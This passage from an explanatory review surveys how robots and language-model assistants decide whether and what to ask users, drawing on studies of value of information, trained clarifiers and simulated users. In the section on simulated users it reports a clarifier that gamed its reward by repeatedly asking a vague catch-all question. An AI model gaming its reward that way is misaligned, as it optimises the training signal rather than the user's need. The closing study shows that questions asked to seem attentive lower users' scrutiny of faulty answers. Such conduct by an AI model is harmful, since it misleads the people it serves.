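One objection is that this changes what people's answers measure. If people care about where the van is heading but learn to ignore it, their answers may fit the model better but reflect their wishes less well. Some participants seem to have felt this conflict. Those who learned to judge by summed reward rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), while those who learned to judge by regret rated theirs at 6.3.

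Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They compare human feedback to a survey, where the wording always affects the answers, and cite evidence that people answer differently when they think they are training an AI. "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral either, because people have to guess whether it refers to the result or the decision. A clearer question would help in cases like the non-refundable room that the user happened to like.

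This defence is convincing when people agree with the rule they are taught, but weaker when the developer chooses a rule because it suits the algorithm. The researchers can't fully test this difference with the game, because they gave everyone the same scoring system and could check the learned reward against it. Someone's feelings about a hotel have no official score, so a developer would at least need to show people the resulting behaviour and ask whether they like it.

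Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up. Instead, the question made people's answers fit the regret model significantly better. One alternative is to ask two clearly worded questions, one about results and one about decisions, and fit a different model to each set of answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets this way because each can contain information that the other lacks.

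### When these methods work

The robot experiments on question selection used between three and seven features, which the researchers had chosen in advance. With so few features, a robot can cover the possible weights with a manageable number of samples and compare hundreds of thousands of candidate questions. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum and lets it vary more flexibly with the features. Someone still has to choose those features, and if they leave out stairs, the robot can't discover through its questions that the user cares about stairs.

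The methods also depend heavily on the answer model, which determines both which question the robot chooses and what it concludes from the answer. Suppose the robot expects people to give the answer that fits their goal 90% of the time, but they find the question harder and do so only 60% of the time. After two matching answers, the robot is 98.8% sure of the goal and stops asking, when it should be only 69% sure. A robot that overestimates how reliable people are will therefore ask too few questions and learn the wrong thing.

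Later work by Habibian and colleagues, cited by Bıyık and colleagues, found that easy questions may make people think the robot hasn't understood something it has already learned. For example, someone who has twice chosen the detour might wonder why the arm is still offering to carry coffee over the laptop.

Finally, the update assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed throughout the questioning. In their main user study, Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features in plain language before they started, to encourage consistent answers. Many people don't have such a ranking ready. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually preferred a more cautious one. Comparisons can help people discover this, but the robot would then combine answers from before and after they changed their minds as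 if their preferences had stayed the same.

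## Clarifying questions from language models

Participants in the robot experiments had agreed to answer a series of questions, but someone who asks an assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon expects a plan. The assistant therefore has to decide first whether to ask anything, and then what to ask. Even a well-chosen question wastes the user's time if the assistant's first guess would have been fine.

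### Whether to ask

The simplest rule is to ask when the chance of misreading the user, multiplied by the trouble a mistake would cause, exceeds the trouble of asking. Suppose the chance is 10% and a question causes the user 1 unit of lost time and irritation. If a mistake would cause 20 units, guessing causes 2 on average, so the assistant should ask. If a mistake would cause 5, guessing causes only 0.5 on average, so the assistant should go ahead.

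Many systems instead ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that this ignores the stakes. The assistant is 90% confident in both cases above, so with a fixed threshold it would ask in both or in neither.

Dong and colleagues use a more general rule from decision theory. Let b be the assistant's probabilities for what the user wants, and V(b) the expected value of the best action it could take given b. The value of information of a question q is

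VoI(q) = average over possible answers of V(b after the answer) − V(b)

and the assistant asks only if this exceeds the cost of asking.

Unlike the simple rule, this one accounts for safe alternatives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone in the party can't manage stairs, putting them in a third-floor flat with no lift would be a loss of 20, and asking is a loss of 1. Under the simple rule, the assistant should ask. But if a hotel with a lift is only 0.5 worse for people who can climb stairs, the assistant can book the hotel without asking, because asking would save only 0.45 on average. A robot arm makes the same choice when it takes the detour without finding out how much the user cares about avoiding the laptop.

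Sometimes the assistant can also do nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a classic analysis that compares doing nothing, asking and acting. The expected value of each option changes linearly with p, the probability that the user wants the action. Suppose the user loses 20 units of value if the assistant books a hotel they don't want, 5 if it fails to book one they do want, and 1 if it asks. The assistant should then book if p is above 95%, do nothing if p is below 20%, and ask in between.

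The value of information, unlike information gain, is zero for a question whose answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test around this idea. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts hidden, and a solver computes how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learns a given fact. Some hidden facts make no difference to the plan, so the test penalises agents that ask about everything.

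Dong and colleagues had language models estimate all the probabilities in their rule. In one test, a model played twenty questions to identify one of 100 animals or diagnose one of 15 diseases. A correct answer was worth 1 for an animal and 10 for a disease. The model assigned each candidate a probability, then estimated how each possible reply to a question would change those probabilities. The table compares its score with that of the best simpler method, such as a confidence threshold, after the researchers tried nine settings at each cost.

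| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

Without any tuning, the method did better when the penalty for asking was low, but it lost at the two highest penalties. In the last row, it scored below an assistant that never asks. That shouldn't happen if its probabilities are accurate, because it would then ask only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeded the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes matter more.

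### Early attempts to join the two fields

Researchers began to combine language models with the older methods in 2023. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues had a language model propose several next actions for a robot and rate how likely each was to be right. They used example tasks to set a cut-off so that the options above it would include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85% of the time. If more than one option remained, the robot asked for help. For example, a robot told to bring the mug from a table with two mugs would ask which one.

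In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues let a language model interview people in open-ended language. Its questions often revealed more about people's preferences than the instructions or examples they wrote unprompted. But the method did not calculate which question was best.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), Handa, Gal and colleagues combined a language model with a separate statistical model. The language model lists the features that might matter and puts the questions into words. The statistical model keeps a probability distribution over the features' weights and chooses the comparisons expected to give the most information about them. This is very close to the robotics approach and depends just as much on its feature list, but a language model writes the list instead of an engineer.

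### Rewarding useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, dropped the feature list and trained a model to write good questions directly. They worked with τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles simulated customers' requests about online shopping and air travel. After each of the agent's actions, a second, smaller model called the clarifier either asks the customer one question or does nothing. Its reward for a question is

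R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

Here G is the customer's true goal as text, L is the length of that text in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. P is the clarifier's own probability for the goal text. The reward for doing nothing is 0, and a question has a positive reward only if the exchange makes the true goal more probable. Without the division by L, the average of this reward over possible goals and answers is the information gain, provided the clarifier's probabilities are right.

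In one conversation, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and settle the difference with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the exchange scores −0.05, because the answer adds nothing. Asking for the payment method scores 0.65, which means that each token of the true goal became almost twice as probable on average. Some of that gain may be luck, because the simulated customer also restated the size, colour and material of the old shoes, which are part of the goal's text but unrelated to payment.

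Deng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier only on shopping tasks. They tested it on 115 new shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, and compared it with versions trained on other rewards.

| Clarifier | Shopping tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
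| Rewarded by a language model that judges questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded only for the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Full reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Only the full reward beat having no clarifier. The judge's failure makes sense, because a question can read well and still reveal nothing. The fourth row is harder to explain. Training compares each question with others written at the same point in the same conversation. Since log P(G | x) is the same for all of them, subtracting it should make no difference unless the two versions treat doing nothing differently. The gains amount to only about two shopping tasks and one or two airline tasks.

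The result looks more solid across different agents. When Deng and colleagues paired the clarifier with five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 0.3 extra steps per task. All five improved, by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained the most, did almost as well with a larger untrained clarifier, but that clarifier asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7.

Clarifying questions could not have helped the weakest agents much. Even when the simulated customer stated the whole goal at the start, the agent in the table completed only 18% of tasks, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information.

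An agent can also resolve some uncertainty without the user. The assistant should look up whether a hotel in Lisbon has a lift rather than ask the user, but only the user knows about the parent and the stairs. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) extends Deng and colleagues' reward to both cases, so that one model learns to write both questions for the user and checks to run on the environment.

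### Rewarding the decision to ask

Deng and colleagues reward questions mainly for their content. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) add a separate reward for the decision to ask. Their system, CIGAsk, answers questions about financial tables and other texts. In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that asked "Could you provide more context?" got the same request back and answered wrongly. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

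CIGAsk receives one reward for the accuracy of its final answer and another for each question it asks, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. It also receives a bonus or penalty depending on whether human annotators marked the query as ambiguous.

| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking gains 0.6 if the query is ambiguous and loses 0.3 if it is clear. If this bonus were the only reward, the model should ask whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. This rule is much like the one for weighing mistakes against questions. The other rewards, and the way training rescales them, will move the threshold somewhat.

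The main test has 1,952 queries about financial tables. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Method | Accuracy score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
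| CIGAsk without the reward for what to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Always asking did worse than never asking, both here and on a second set of queries about written passages, but slightly better on a third set, where 79% of queries were ambiguous. A model told to decide for itself asked more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones, so a prompt alone wasn't enough. The model rarely asked when trained without the bonus. When trained without the reward for content, it asked often but made poorer use of the answers.

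Only about 16% of the queries are ambiguous, so CIGAsk's rates of 87% on ambiguous queries and 26% on clear ones mean that about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. In 100 queries, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. A version built on a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, did much better. It asked about 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones, so most of its questions would be justified.

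Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be chance. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered accuracy to about 0.70, which is below the score with no bonus. CIGAsk scores its questions with a frozen copy of the model. When the model being trained did the scoring instead, accuracy fell to 0.607, a drop large enough to take seriously. This was presumably because the scoring standard kept shifting during training. Deng and colleagues let their clarifier score its own questions, so it might also do better with a frozen copy.

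### What changed from robotics

A language model can ask about anything, not only features listed in advance, which removes one of the worst limits of the older methods. But nobody can score every possible question, and many of the easiest ones to write are useless. *CONTRA* (2026), a system for programming assistants, restores some of the older methods' selectivity. It generates a set of candidate questions and checks each before asking it, partly to see whether the answer would change how the program behaves.

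The older methods also kept an explicit distribution over goals, which showed what the robot was still unsure of and when it could stop asking. A trained clarifier keeps no such distribution. It can't compute its reward while serving a real customer, because the formula requires the customer's true goal. It has only learned to write the kind of question that earned high rewards in training. If its customers or tasks change, nothing in the method would show that its questions had become less useful. Dong and colleagues' method does produce a distribution, but only over a list of candidates given in advance, and it relies on the model to estimate the probabilities well.

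Training is also difficult, because Deng and colleagues need every customer's true goal, and CIGAsk needs the correct answer and a label for ambiguity. This information is easy to provide for a shoe exchange. For a weekend in Lisbon, somebody would have to write down everything the user cares about, including things the user hadn't thought of, and a developer who could get that from people wouldn't need to train a model to ask. Robots didn't need such a record because they learned from the answers alone, but they did need a model of how people answer.

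### Simulated users

Training takes hundreds of thousands of questions, too many to ask real people, so both systems learned from language models that play the user. Deng and colleagues first used τ-bench's standard simulated customer, which is meant to be cooperative. Their clarifier soon learned to ask "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" repeatedly, because the customer revealed the next part of the goal each time. The researchers then wrote a stricter customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's all." This fixed the immediate problem, but the questions the clarifier learns to ask now depend on a few lines of instructions to a simulated customer.

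Training can also suffer when the simulated user answers inaccurately. CIGAsk was normally trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user. When Li and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters instead, CIGAsk's accuracy fell to 0.677 and it asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. The small model's answers matched the user's intention in only one of eight conversations they checked by hand. A model with 7 billion parameters got all eight right and worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

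In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered more details, rarely complained and were far more polite. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and instructions to behave more like people made one model less realistic overall.

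The effect on research on clarification is hard to predict, because a user who volunteers everything makes questions look unnecessary, while one who answers every question fully and correctly makes them look more useful than they are. Scoring errors may matter as much. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Deng and colleagues measured their gains of a few points with that check. Even Zhou and colleagues' participants were acting out goals from written instructions, so they knew exactly what they wanted, which real customers often don't.

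Researchers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests coding agents on incomplete requirements, another model reviews each reply from the simulated client to make sure it doesn't go beyond the question. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recordings of real programming sessions. When 16 people judged the imitations of themselves, they marked about half of the replies "Sounds like me" and 10% to 15% "Not like me".

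### Questions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

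This is roughly the right pattern according to the theory, since complex tasks leave more room for serious mistakes. But a count of questions doesn't show whether they were worth asking, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. Claude also classified the sessions itself. Anthropic's later analysis, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude therefore settles many details without asking. That is probably right for most of them, because a programmer can run the result and ask for changes. The same reasoning doesn't apply to booking a non-refundable room, which a traveller can't test first.

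All of these methods treat the drawback of a question as the time and effort of answering it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found another drawback in an experiment with 180 people. Each person used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. In one example, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

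| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked less. They accepted 60% of the assistant's faulty answers when the fault was in something it had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because the assistant's answers matched the preferences these people had just given, while the other group got preferences chosen at random. But matching someone's preference about installation is no evidence that the lock will arrive on time.

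At these rates, an assistant's questions would have to reduce the number of faulty answers by at least a quarter to keep people from accepting more of them than before. The questions in this experiment couldn't reduce the faults, because Zheng and colleagues had planted the same number for both groups. A good question about stairs might well prevent that many mistakes, but a question asked mainly to seem attentive would leave the user worse off.
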